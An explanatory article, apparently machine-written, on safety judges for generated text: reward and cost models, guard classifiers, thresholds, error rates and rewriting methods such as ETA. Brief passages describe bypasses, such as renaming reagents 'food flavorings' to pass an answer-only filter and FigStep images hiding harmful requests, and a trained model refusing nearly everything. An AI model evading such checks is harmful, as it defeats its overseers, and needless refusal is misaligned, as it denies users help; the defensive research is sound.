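# Scoring the Safety of Generated Text with Reward Models, and Rewriting Answers That Fail

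## How a finished answer is scored and rewritten

Corrective rewriting is a safety measure for chatbots and other products built on large language models. One model drafts an answer. Before the user sees the draft, a second model gives it a safety score, and if the score is bad, the system edits the draft or replaces it with a new one. The second model can be a reward model, which has learned from human comparisons of answers to give any answer a single number, with higher numbers meaning better answers. The system does not change the model that wrote the draft. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls methods of this kind test-time filtering and contrasts them with cleaning the training data or training the model on human preferences.

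Reward models began as training tools. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of fitting a language model to people's preferences, the reward model grades the language model's answers during training, and the training makes highly graded answers more likely. Developers can later reuse the reward model for other tasks, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). Researchers then used reward models to score finished outputs and pick the best one, without further training the language model. In *ETA*, Ding, Li and Zhang (2024) also used the score to decide which answers needed correcting. Safety classifiers began as tools for moderating posts that people write. Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, pioneered fine-tuning language models to check both requests and answers, according to *Defensive M2S* (2026).

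### One answer through the system

Suppose a user asks a household assistant how to clear a blocked kitchen sink quickly. The draft answer recommends a plunger, then bleach, then a vinegar rinse if the water still hasn't drained. Mixing bleach and vinegar releases chlorine gas, so the draft is dangerous even though the request is harmless. The system would handle the draft as follows, with scores invented for this example.

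1. It holds the draft back and sends the request and the draft to a reward model.
2. The reward model returns −1.3, on a scale where high means safe.
3. The system compares −1.3 with the threshold, the value at which it stops releasing answers as they stand. The operator has set the threshold at 0, and the draft falls short.
4. The system corrects the draft. The new version keeps the plunger, drops the vinegar and warns against mixing cleaning products.
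5. The new version goes to the reward model, scores 2.1 and reaches the user.

A draft with a score of 0.7 would have gone out unchanged, and the user would have noticed at most a pause.

The trigger is the rule that uses the scores to decide whether to intervene. In the example, it is a single comparison. Joshi and colleagues give a more general form with several scores $S_1, \dots, S_m$, each with its own threshold $\lambda_j$, where a high score is bad. The system checks the scores in order of priority, and the first one with $S_j > \lambda_j$ determines what it does. For instance, it might withhold an unsafe answer and make a second attempt at a repetitive one.

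At step 4 the operator can block the draft, retry or rewrite. Blocking is the simplest option, but the user gets a fixed refusal and no help with the blocked sink. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a serious drawback for the provider, since a user who gets no answer may leave the service. A retry discards the draft and has the model answer again. A rewrite keeps the draft and changes only what is wrong with it. Systems can also combine these actions. For example, *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a university assistant for questions about academic policy that automatically corrects minor violations in a draft and rejects drafts with major ones.

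Retries often take the form of best-of-N. The model generates N candidate answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to the request $x$, the judge scores each of them, and the system keeps the one with the best score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{i = 1, \dots, N} s(x, y_i)$$

Four new answers to the sink question might score −0.9, 0.4, 2.1 and 1.6, and the system would send the third. The procedure only ranks the candidates, so if all four had scored below 0, the winner would still have failed the check. An operator therefore also needs a fallback. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that deployments state both the blocking threshold and the fallback action, because nobody else can reproduce the filter's behaviour without them.

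### Three kinds of safety judge

Any model that can grade an answer can replace the reward model at step 2. A model in this role is called a safety judge, and developers use three kinds.

A reward model is usually an existing language model with a small scoring network on top, which turns the model's internal state into one number. It takes a request and an answer as input and outputs the number without giving reasons. It is trained to give the answer people preferred a higher score than the other answer. A reward model that scores only harm, also called a cost model, uses the opposite scale, where positive numbers mean unsafe and negative numbers mean safe. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) and *RRC* (2026) also apply the term to "generative" reward models, which write out their preference in words and are more like LLM judges.

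A guard model is a classifier trained on labelled examples to sort requests or answers into safe and unsafe. Many also give the probability that the text is unsafe, which can serve as the safety score (higher means less safe). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of guard models from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained on 1.19 million examples. The version for complete answers takes in a safety policy, a list of harm categories and the conversation. It returns three lines, which give a verdict (safe, unsafe or controversial), the category of harm, and whether the answer refuses the request. The operator decides whether controversial answers go through.

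An LLM judge is a general language model prompted with the criteria to check. It returns a verdict or a rating, often with reasons, and an operator can change the policy by editing the prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has features of both a guard model and an LLM judge. OpenAI trained it specifically for classification, but it takes a written policy along with the content and returns a conclusion with its reasoning, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains.

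All three are interchangeable because the trigger needs only a number or a label. *CompanionSafe* (2026), for example, tests three general models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and three specialised classifiers on the same 857 examples. The three kinds can still differ in quality, and which does best depends on the material. In *SafeSearch* (2025), a study of agents that search the web, Llama Guard 4 agreed with human safety labels 78.1% of the time, and two prompted general models did clearly better. By contrast, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples could still outperform a model that reasons from the policy.

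These kinds of scorer also fail in different ways. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a guard model that learns to predict one label can come to rely on features of the request that tend to accompany unsafe examples, when it should judge the answer. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) lists two other problems: guard models may misjudge an answer that opens with a refusal and then helps anyway, and the wording of the prompt is a known weak point for LLM judges. For a scalar reward model, people's comparisons may have rewarded clarity or politeness along with safety, and the single score does not show which of them raised it.

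### False alarms, misses and distribution shift

A safety judge can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a safe answer that the judge flags as unsafe, and a miss is an unsafe answer that it passes as safe. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) measured both for four guard models on 100 answers, half of them labelled unsafe by a majority of three human annotators. The counts below are calculated from the error rates they measured for the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

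| | Judge flags the answer | Judge passes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| People call it unsafe (50) | 44 | 6 misses |
| People call it safe (50) | 11 false alarms | 39 |

The miss rate is 6 out of 50, or 12%, and the false-alarm rate is 11 out of 50, or 22%. If the judge gives a numeric score, a stricter threshold catches more unsafe answers but also flags more safe ones.

The test's even split of safe and unsafe answers makes the judge's flags look more reliable than they would be if unsafe answers were rare. Suppose that only 1 answer in 100 is unsafe. Out of 10,000 answers, a judge with the same error rates would catch 88 of the 100 unsafe ones and flag 2,178 of the 9,900 safe ones, so about 96% of its flags would be false alarms. Blocking every flagged answer would deny some 2,000 people a good answer, while rewriting may give them a slightly different good answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation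 Constitutional Classifiers* uses similar reasoning to argue that more false alarms are acceptable from a low-compute first check if a flag leads to a second, better classifier instead of a refusal.

A judge's error rates also depend on the text it scores. Distribution shift is a difference between the answers a judge was trained or tested on and those it scores in use. Eiras and colleagues created such a shift by having a language model retell their 100 answers as stories. A human annotator gave every retold answer the same label as before. On the stories, the HarmBench classifier's misses rose from 6 to 18, while its false alarms fell from 11 to 7. Llama Guard 3's false alarms rose from 6 to 9, and it had one fewer miss.

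The surrounding context can have a similar effect. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), adding harmless Wikipedia documents to the context made guard models more likely to judge requests safe, which reduced false alarms but also hid unsafe content. In *GRAM* (2025), reward models that return a number did better than generative ones on test data like their training data, but worse on unfamiliar data. Corrective rewriting may add another shift, because the judge at step 5 scores text that a correction has already altered, perhaps into a style that was rare in the judge's training examples.

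### Why check the answer, and at what cost

A system could check only the request. This uses less compute because a blocked request never reaches the main model, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out. But a request check would have rightly let the sink question through, and would then have missed the chlorine gas danger in the answer.

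The opposite mismatch, a harmless answer to a harmful request, is more common in the dataset from *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025). Of 18,768 answers to harmful requests, 6,091 were harmless, about a third. Of 10,314 answers to harmless requests, 160 were harmful. The researchers wrote many of the harmful answers with an uncensored model, so the proportions don't show how common either mismatch is in real traffic, but both occur. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) attributes needless refusals by models that handle images and text to this mismatch. A filter on requests presumes that a risky question will get a harmful answer, so it blocks questions that the model would have answered with a warning, legal advice or its own refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a similar change in training. Earlier training taught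 the model to comply or refuse based on the apparent intent of the request, while the new method penalises unsafe content in the answer in proportion to its severity.

The judge still needs the request as context. Anthropic's testers got past a filter that checked only answers by having the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which looks harmless without the request. A classifier given both the request and the answer cut successful attacks by more than half, but needed 50% more computation.

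Scoring answers adds computation and delay. The first generation of Anthropic's classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. The later version adds about 1%, using a lightweight check on the model's internal states to screen every exchange and pass on only suspicious ones. Guard models commonly have billions of parameters and cause noticeable delay, and LLM judges are expensive at scale, according to *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026). OpenAI runs small classifiers first to choose what to send to a slower model that reads the policy, and sometimes lets that model finish after the user has the text. Best-of-N multiplies the computation because the system must write and score N answers.

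Delay is harder to eliminate. Chatbots usually display text while the model is still writing, but some judges need the whole answer before they can score it. Li and colleagues compare the two ways to use such a judge. The system can hold the answer until the check is done, which makes the user wait, or it can display the text immediately and withdraw it if it fails the check. In the second case, the user has already read the text, so a rewrite comes too late to protect them. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) compares several judges and lists Llama Guard 3 and 4, WildGuard and ShieldGemma as unable to check token by token.

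Other judges check the text as it appears. Li and colleagues built a monitor that did about as well as a full check after seeing 18% of an answer on average. But a half-finished answer lacks later context, to which *FreoStream* (2026) attributes both false alarms on sensitive but harmless text and misses under attack. Zhao and colleagues measured a drop of about two points in F1, a score that combines misses and false alarms, when they moved from complete answers to streaming. They also tried correcting the text during streaming. Their system holds back 40 tokens and, when the guard model flags the text, rolls it back and tries again, up to five times. Users would wait for about 70 extra tokens on average, and 101 when the model first writes out its reasoning.

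### Two questions for the evidence

The value of scoring and rewriting answers depends on whether the score separates safe from unsafe text and whether acting on it gives users better answers.

An answer can pass a safety check without being helpful, because a refusal is nearly always safe. Zhao and colleagues trained a small language model with their guard model's verdict as the only reward. The share of its answers that WildGuard, a separate guard model, labelled safe rose from 64.7% to 100%, but the share of refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When they added a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, 98.1% of answers were safe and 5.3% were refusals. The experiment concerned training, but a rewriter that replaced every flagged draft with a refusal would also pass the check at step 5.

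Studies usually report an unsafe rate, the share of final answers that an evaluator labels unsafe. The evaluator is often another safety judge. In the rollback experiment, correction reduced the unsafe rate from 52.5% to 14.3% according to an LLM judge, and from 35.3% to 4.3% according to WildGuard. Both judged answers to the same test requests, nearly all of which were harmful. Quality ratings, which came from the same LLM judge rather than from users, rose from 50.0 to 66.4.

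## How a reward model learns to score safety

In the sink example, the system compared a score of −1.3 with a threshold of 0. That check works only if 0 has a fixed meaning, such as the border between safe and unsafe answers. The usual training method teaches a reward model to rank answers but does not set this border. To set it, some researchers train on safe and unsafe labels as well as comparisons, and others train on labels alone.

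### Learning from comparisons

Each training example for a reward model holds a request, two answers and a record of which answer a person preferred. Training needs a rule that turns the model's scores for the two answers into the probability of that preference. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) note in *Safe RLHF* that most earlier work uses the Bradley–Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons of any kind.

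The model gives each answer $y$ to a request $x$ a score $R(x, y)$ and turns the score into a positive strength, $e^{R(x,y)}$. The probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is the first answer's share of the combined strength:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_w)}}{e^{R(x,y_w)} + e^{R(x,y_l)}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{R(x,y_w)}$ gives a simpler form:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l))}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)$$

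Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If two answers to the sink question score 2.1 and 0.4, the difference is 1.7, and the model predicts that people will prefer the first about 85% of the time.

Training adjusts the network to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice it minimises the average of a loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability:

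$$L_R = -\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the person preferred the answer that scored 2.1, the loss is 0.17. If the person preferred the other answer, the loss is 1.87, and training lowers the 2.1 and raises the other answer's score. The strength of the correction is one minus the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The network therefore changes a lot after a confident mistake and very little after a pair it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

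### The missing zero point

The loss contains the two scores only as a difference. Suppose that every answer to a given request gains the same constant $b(x)$:

$$\big(R(x,y_w) + b(x)\big) - \big(R(x,y_l) + b(x)\big) = R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)$$

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted probabilities or the loss, because both depend only on the difference between two scores. The dangerous draft about the sink scored −1.3 and its corrected version 2.1. Adding 10 to both gives 8.7 and 12.1, which fit the comparisons equally well, but a system with a threshold of 0 would then release both answers, including the one whose advice would produce chlorine gas.

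The constant can also differ from one request to the next, so comparing answers to the same request does not guarantee that a score of 2 on a cooking question and a score of 2 on a medical question mean equal safety. In practice a single network scores every request, which somewhat limits this variation, and an operator can look for a workable threshold by checking scores against labelled answers. But the comparisons themselves do not show whether an answer is safe, only whether it is safer than another. If an annotator ranks three sets of instructions for making a bomb, the least harmful set wins both of its comparisons, just as the safest of three harmless answers would.

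This problem affects the trigger, which depends on a single answer's score, but not best-of-N selection, because adding the same constant to every answer's score does not change which answer scores highest.

### Adding labels to fix zero

Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on two kinds of human judgment about harm. Annotators first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, then ranked the answers to each request from less to more harmful. A higher cost $C(x,y)$ means a more harmful answer.

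Take a pair in which annotators judged answer $a$ more harmful than answer $b$. Each answer also has a sign $s$, which is +1 if its label is unsafe and −1 if its label is safe. The loss for the pair has three terms:

$$L_C = -\log \sigma(C_a - C_b) \;-\; \log \sigma(s_a C_a) \;-\; \log \sigma(s_b C_b)$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss again, but it compares answers by harm instead of preference. The other two terms are small when an unsafe answer has a cost well above zero and a safe answer has a cost well below zero. Suppose $a$ is unsafe with a cost of +1.2 and $b$ is safe with a cost of −0.4.

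| Term | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ is more harmful than $b$ | $-\log \sigma(1.2 - (-0.4)) = -\log \sigma(1.6)$ | 0.184 |
| $a$ is unsafe | $-\log \sigma(+1 \times 1.2) = -\log \sigma(1.2)$ | 0.263 |
| $b$ is safe | $-\log \sigma(-1 \times -0.4) = -\log \sigma(0.4)$ | 0.513 |
| Total | | 0.960 |

The safe answer contributes the most because its cost is close to zero. If both costs increase by 1, the first term stays at 0.184, but the safe answer's cost rises to +0.6 and the total rises to 1.326. With the labels, the scores can no longer move up or down together without a penalty.

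Dai and colleagues show that the label terms are Bradley–Terry comparisons too. They imagine a virtual answer $y_0$ that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. Labelling an answer unsafe then amounts to judging it more harmful than $y_0$, which has the probability

$$P(y \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(C(x,y) - 0\big) = \sigma\big(C(x,y)\big)$$

Labelling $y$ safe means judging the virtual answer $y_0$ more harmful than $y$, which has probability $\sigma(-C(x,y))$. Nobody has to write the virtual answer, because only its cost enters the formula. Each answer's cost also corresponds to a predicted probability that a person would call that answer unsafe, which is 77% for a cost of +1.2 and 40% for a cost of −0.4.

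The researchers built the cost model for training. They rewarded a language model for helpfulness while keeping its average cost at or below a limit, and did not use the cost model to check answers before release. Corrective rewriting can use the same cost score, but it depends more on scoring each answer accurately, because errors in opposite directions no longer cancel out in an average.

### Where the labels come from

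The meaning of a zero score depends on what the annotators counted as unsafe. Dai and colleagues followed the annotation method of *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built mainly from questions that people had written to draw harmful answers from chatbots. Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model, generated the answers. The larger version of the dataset has 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 different question-answer pairs, and about 55% of the labels are "unsafe".

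Annotators checked each question-and-answer pair against 14 kinds of harm, including hate speech, privacy violations, drugs and self-harm, and called it safe only if it posed no risk of any kind on the list. They judged the question and answer together, so a harmful question with an answer that defused it could count as safe. Then they ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. An answer can rank high on both, as detailed instructions for making methamphetamine would.

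Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made annotators more consistent. Dai and colleagues measured agreement of 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when annotators gave a single overall preference. People find it much easier to say whether an answer is safe than to say which of two answers is safer. In BeaverTails, annotators agreed on 81.7% of safety labels but only 60.9% of harm rankings, where two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time.

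Some of the harmlessness rankings also just repeat the safety labels, because Ji and colleagues required annotators to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one. A comparison adds information only when both answers have the same label, and people probably disagree most on those pairs.

Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each of three rounds, and another on the combined data from all three. They tested each model on held-out examples from its own dataset.

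| Cost model | Ranks the pair correctly | Puts the answer on the correct side of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| Round 2 | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| Round 3 | 74.2% | 85.9% |
| All rounds | 70.4% | 85.8% |

The figures in the second column matter most for a trigger. They fell by about ten points after the first round, when researchers began adding new attack questions and the answers came from language models that had already received safety training. The combined model misclassified about one answer in seven. The table does not separate these errors into false alarms and misses, and accuracy could well be lower on another product's answers.

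*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a successor dataset, records how severe each harm is. This time, people and AI together labelled 265,000 question–answer pairs, using 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. A minor harm is short-lived, and the person recovers without outside help. A moderate harm usually breaks the law and may call for professional or government intervention. A severe harm is widespread and lasting, often affects whole groups, and takes national or international resources to repair. The dataset also has 166,800 preference comparisons.

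The researchers trained a guard model on these labels. It distinguished safe from unsafe pairs with 93% accuracy and flagged 7.7% of the safe ones by mistake. It gave the correct harm level to 85% of the moderate cases but only 47% of the minor ones. The loss that Dai and colleagues use for a cost model cannot represent these levels, because its sign can only be +1 or −1. The label terms treat an insult and a plan for a mass poisoning the same way, so any difference in their costs has to come from comparisons.

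### Can comparisons overpower the labels?

When both answers in a pair are safe, the terms of the loss conflict. Suppose one answer to the sink question recommends a plunger and another recommends a plunger and boiling water. Both are safe, but an annotator who has to rank them will probably call the second more harmful because of the risk of scalding. The comparison term then raises the second answer's cost, while the term for its safe label lowers it.

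Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the comparisons increasingly outweigh the labels as the number of answers to a request grows, and can push the less safe of two harmless answers into the unsafe range. A request with $k$ answers has $k$ labels but $k(k-1)/2$ possible comparisons, so three answers give three of each, while six give six labels and 15 comparisons.

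They support this with a small calculation. One safe answer has a fixed cost of −0.9, and annotators always judge a second safe answer to be more harmful. With $N$ comparisons and $K$ labels, the best cost $C_2$ for the second answer satisfies

$$K\,\sigma(C_2) = N\,\sigma(-0.9 - C_2)$$

The left side is the downward pull of the labels, and the right side is the upward pull of the comparisons. With five answers, there are twice as many comparisons as labels, and the solution is about +0.1, so the cost model would classify a safe answer as unsafe.

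This calculation does not match the loss in Safe RLHF, which includes both labels every time it includes a pair, so the label of an answer that appears in more comparisons is counted more often. With equal weights the equation becomes $\sigma(C_2) = \sigma(-0.9 - C_2)$, which gives $C_2 = -0.45$, on the safe side, whatever the number of answers. The result does depend on the exact weighting. The formula in BeaverTails averages the label term over single answers, which halves its weight, and the same calculation then gives about +0.1 again.

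The result also depends on fixing the safer answer's cost at −0.9. In real training, both the comparison and the label push that cost lower, so the second answer's cost can also be below zero while remaining higher than the first. A model can satisfy all the labels and rankings if it places the safe answers in order below zero and the unsafe ones in order above it. The opposing pulls exist and could cause errors in a network of limited size trained on inconsistent rankings, but the counting argument does not show that they must.

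The same paper also claims that the loss is high when a cost model scores a pair correctly, but its calculation puts the safe answer where Dai and colleagues put the more harmful one. For a safe answer with a cost of −0.916 and an unsafe one with a cost of 2.609, it reports a loss of 12.2. In Dai and colleagues' order, the loss is about 0.44.

The paper's example scores are more persuasive. Someone writing a book asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the answer is that it can't be done without a lockpick, so the character should call a locksmith or wait. The Safe RLHF cost model gives this answer 0.80, where anything above zero means unsafe. Another request is for sensitive information from government databases. The answer refuses, calls social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and tells the user not to try it. It gets 0.70. Pandit and colleagues attribute such scores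 to alarming words in harmless answers, a different explanation from the number of comparisons. A cost model trained only on labels could learn to do the same if such words mostly appeared in unsafe training examples.

Their larger test points to many more false alarms. They took 1,000 answers from a language model trained with Safe RLHF, and human experts checked them for safety. The Safe RLHF cost model passed only 94, of which the experts called 86 safe. Pandit and colleagues' own scorer passed 786, of which the experts called 714 safe. The Safe RLHF cost model must have flagged at least 628 safe answers. The newer scorer also passed more unsafe answers, 72 compared with 8. The questions came from the researchers' own collection, which favours a scorer trained on similar material, but a gap this large would matter to anyone planning to use the older cost model as a filter.

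### What a label-only scorer loses

Pandit and colleagues propose a classifier that scores answers between 0 and 1, where higher means less safe. They fine-tuned the last six layers of Llama 2 7B Chat on 2,500 answers labeled safe or unsafe. The training loss is the Safe RLHF loss without its comparison term. In the worked example above, the remaining label terms would give 0.263 + 0.513 = 0.776.

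Such a scorer has a clear threshold at 0.5, and annotators agree more often on its training labels. But its score estimates how likely an answer is to be unsafe, not how harmful it is. A clear insult and a clear recipe for nerve gas could both score 0.99. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their binary labels leave out partial risks and degrees of harm. They also told annotators to label any potentially harmful information unsafe, whatever the user intended, so the scorer may flag answers that would be appropriate for a chemistry teacher or a security researcher.

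These losses may be acceptable when the system only has to decide whether to release or correct an answer. They matter more when it must choose among several candidates near the border between safe and unsafe, or respond to severe harm differently from minor harm. A cost model trained on comparisons has some information about such differences, but that information is noisy because annotators agreed on only about 61% of harm rankings.

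Experiments on training language models give mixed evidence. In BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each kind of harm, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting language models with the original Alpaca-7B. The model trained with the ranking-based cost model won 82.6% of the comparisons on harmlessness, while the versions trained with classifiers won 64.5% or 59.1%, depending on how they combined the 14 probabilities. Pandit and colleagues found the opposite, with people preferring their model to the Safe RLHF model on harmlessness at a win rate of 59.5%. But they changed both the scorer and the training objective, so the two effects can't be separated. Neither experiment tested the scorers as a check on finished answers.

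### Turning a guard model's words into a score

A guard model usually writes its verdict as a word, and an operator can get a number from the probabilities behind that word. Before a language model writes its next word, it assigns a probability to every word it could write. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, take the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" and ignore the rest:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{p(\text{safe} \mid x, y)}{p(\text{safe} \mid x, y) + p(\text{unsafe} \mid x, y)}$$

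If the guard model gives "safe" a probability of 0.60 and "unsafe" 0.20, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. A higher score means safer text, whereas a higher cost means less safe text. The formula is equivalent to applying the logistic function to $\log p(\text{safe}) - \log p(\text{unsafe})$, which is zero when the two words are equally likely. Like a cost model, a guard model therefore has a built-in boundary between safe and unsafe, at a score of 0.5. Lee and colleagues used the score as a reward in one training run, where a continuous number gave more information than a safe-or-unsafe verdict.

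Such a score is easiest to use if it is calibrated, meaning that about 75% of answers with a score of 0.75 are safe. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, measured the calibration error of several scorers, where 0 is perfect. Llama Guard 3 had an error of 0.051 on one common safety dataset, 0.119 on BeaverTails and 0.169 on CoSApien, which tests special policies such as those of a film producer or a language school. The last figure means the stated probabilities were off by roughly 17 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues also observe that classifiers tend to give probabilities very close to 0 or 1. Moving the threshold for such a classifier may change few decisions until it reaches the extremes.

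A guard model's confidence is also a weak guide to which of two answers is safer. On comparisons from the Safe RLHF data, Llama Guard 3 picked the safer answer 59.4% of the time and another guard model, ShieldGemma, 59.0%. Jiang and colleagues' own reward model reached 76.3%, but it was trained on comparisons from that dataset.

### Scores that follow a written policy

All of these scorers except Jiang and colleagues' Configurable Safety Reward Model learn a fixed definition of what is unsafe. Moving the threshold makes them stricter or more lenient about all kinds of content at once. An operator who wants to allow fictional violence but ban gambling advice would have to retrain them or use a scorer that takes the policy as input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as input but writes out its reasoning before the verdict, while the Configurable Safety Reward Model gives a score directly.

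The model is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It reads a policy, the conversation and the latest answer. The policy lists categories and describes what each one prohibits. The score again comes from the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", including spelling variants such as "Safe", and a high score means safe.

The training has a label part and a comparison part, much like Safe RLHF, but the comparison is between two policies. The answer stays the same, and it should receive a higher safety score under the more lenient policy. If $z$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", the loss is

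$$L = -\log \sigma\big(z(\text{lenient}) - z(\text{strict}) - m\big)$$

where $m$ sets how far apart the two scores should be. The paper prints the strict policy first, which would reward the opposite behaviour and looks like a slip. As in the Bradley–Terry loss, a constant added to both scores cancels out, and it is the label part that fixes the border.

The researchers needed pairs of policies that reliably differed in strictness. For each kind of harm, they had a language model list specific violations, such as images of severed body parts under "violence", and sort them by severity. The model then rewrote the policy to ban only the worst violations, or progressively more of them. The rewrites did not always differ as intended, so the researchers tested each pair on conversations that broke the original rule. They kept a pair only if they were 95% confident that the stricter wording caught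 more than 95% of what the lenient wording caught. When they checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand, 85 had the intended order of strictness.

They also changed which categories appeared in the policy. Adding a suitable category could change an answer's label from safe to unsafe, and removing one could do the reverse. This training raised the F1 score on the special policies in CoSApien from 0.815 to 0.946. The calibration error on the same test was 0.076, less than half of Llama Guard 3's. On DynaBench, a set of policies written to be logically demanding, the reward model scored only slightly higher than the original Llama model prompted with the policy, with an F1 of 0.758 against 0.734. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.131.

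Some policies in DynaBench were too long for the model to process, so the researchers used a keyword search to select the 20 categories most relevant to the conversation. In a check, the top ten results included the violated category more than 90% of the time. When the search misses the relevant category, the scorer lacks the rule it needs to judge the conversation.

The model does not follow the policy perfectly. With a strict policy, it flagged 84.3% of BeaverTails answers that broke one rule. When the researchers deleted that rule, it still flagged about 72%. When they replaced the rule with one that explicitly allowed the content, the share fell to about 14%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the remaining flags to common safety norms the model learned in training. An operator who wants to permit something therefore has to allow it explicitly in the policy, because removing the prohibition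 changes the score much less.

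## An experiment on score-triggered correction: Evaluating Then Aligning

A reward model trained on comparisons has no built-in threshold between safe and unsafe, but developers can choose one by looking at its scores on known examples. Ding and colleagues did so in Evaluating Then Aligning (ETA), which they posted in October 2024 and revised in February 2025. ETA protects vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It checks the image and the finished answer, and if both look unsafe, the vision-language model writes a new answer while a reward model helps select each sentence. ETA needs no further training.

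### Why images get past safety training

A vision-language model joins an image encoder to an existing language model. The encoder turns a picture into vectors (lists of numbers), and a connector converts them into the form the language model takes words in. The language model has usually learned to refuse harmful requests in text, but the same request often succeeds when part of it is in a picture. Ding and colleagues attribute this to a difference between word and image vectors. Words come from a fixed vocabulary, so safety training covers a limited set of word vectors, while image vectors can take any value and often lie far from all of these.

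To test the idea, the researchers replaced each image vector with the vector of the closest word fragment. A photo of knives became a string of fragments that included "weapons" several times. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model from 2023, then refused a question about explosives that it had answered before. Across 265 harmful prompts, its unsafe rate fell from 46.0% to 39.3%, and that of the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B fell from 40.8% to 24.9%. But the replacement also removes much of the picture's detail, and that loss could itself make harmful answers less likely.

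### The algorithm

ETA handles a question with an image in five steps.

1. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, compares the image with a fixed sentence. The sentence states that the image contains unsafe content and lists types such as porn, violence and private material. A similarity of 0.16 or more flags the image.
2. The vision-language model writes a complete draft.
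3. ArmoRM, a general reward model built on Llama 3 8B, scores the draft. A high score means safe, and a score of 0.06 or less flags the draft.
4. If only one check raises a flag, or neither does, ETA releases the draft unchanged.
5. If both raise a flag, ETA discards the draft and starts a new answer with the words "As an AI assistant,". The vision-language model writes five candidates for each sentence, and ETA keeps the best one before moving to the next.

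The image score in step 1 is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the image, $C_I(x_I)$, and its vector for the fixed sentence, $C_T(P)$, with negative values set to zero:

$$S_{\text{pre}}(x_I) = \max\big(\cos(C_I(x_I), C_T(P)),\, 0\big)$$

In step 5, ETA scores each candidate for the $i$-th sentence, $O_i$, with

$$S(x_I, O_i) = \alpha\, S_u(x_I, O_i) + S_{\text{post}}(O_{\le i})$$

Here $S_{\text{post}}$ is the reward model's score for the whole answer so far, including the candidate sentence. $S_u$ is the CLIP similarity between the image and the candidate, which is higher for sentences about the image. The weight $\alpha$ is 0 for the first sentence and $1/i$ for each later sentence $i$, so relevance has a weight of one half in the second sentence and one third in the third.

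Suppose one candidate for the third sentence has a reward score of 0.10 and a similarity of 0.24, for a total of 0.10 + 0.24/3 = 0.18. Another has a reward score of 0.12 and a similarity of 0.15, for a total of 0.12 + 0.15/3 = 0.17. ETA keeps the first, although the second is safer according to the reward model.

The procedure uses a lot of computation when it runs. An eight-sentence answer takes 40 candidate sentences and 40 calls to the reward model. ETA then releases the new answer without comparing its score with 0.06, so the chosen answer can still be bad. This check would need almost no extra computation, because the reward model has already scored the complete text when ETA chooses the last sentence.

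### Hiding the question from the reward model

ArmoRM reads only text, which is a problem when the harm is in the image. In one attack from the FigStep benchmark, the image shows a typed heading about evading the police above an empty numbered list. The written question asks only for about 100 words on each item. A reward model that reads this question without the image may score a completed list above a refusal, because the list does what the user asked.

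Ding and colleagues therefore replace the user's question with a fixed instruction before they score the answer. This instruction calls for a response without safety issues and describes how to score one. Answers that give harmful instructions should score low. Refusals with helpful advice should score high, as should answers that are only a word, a number or a phrase.

Ding and colleagues compared the two formats on harmful and harmless answers to prompts from MM-SafetyBench, a set of image-based attacks. Their conference slides give the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the scores of safe and unsafe answers, which measures how much the two distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. It was 0.21 with the fixed instruction and 0.07 with the original question. The fixed instruction clearly separates the scores better, but the distributions still overlap a great deal. If they were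 bell curves of equal width with a divergence of 0.21, even the best threshold would misclassify about 37% of answers.

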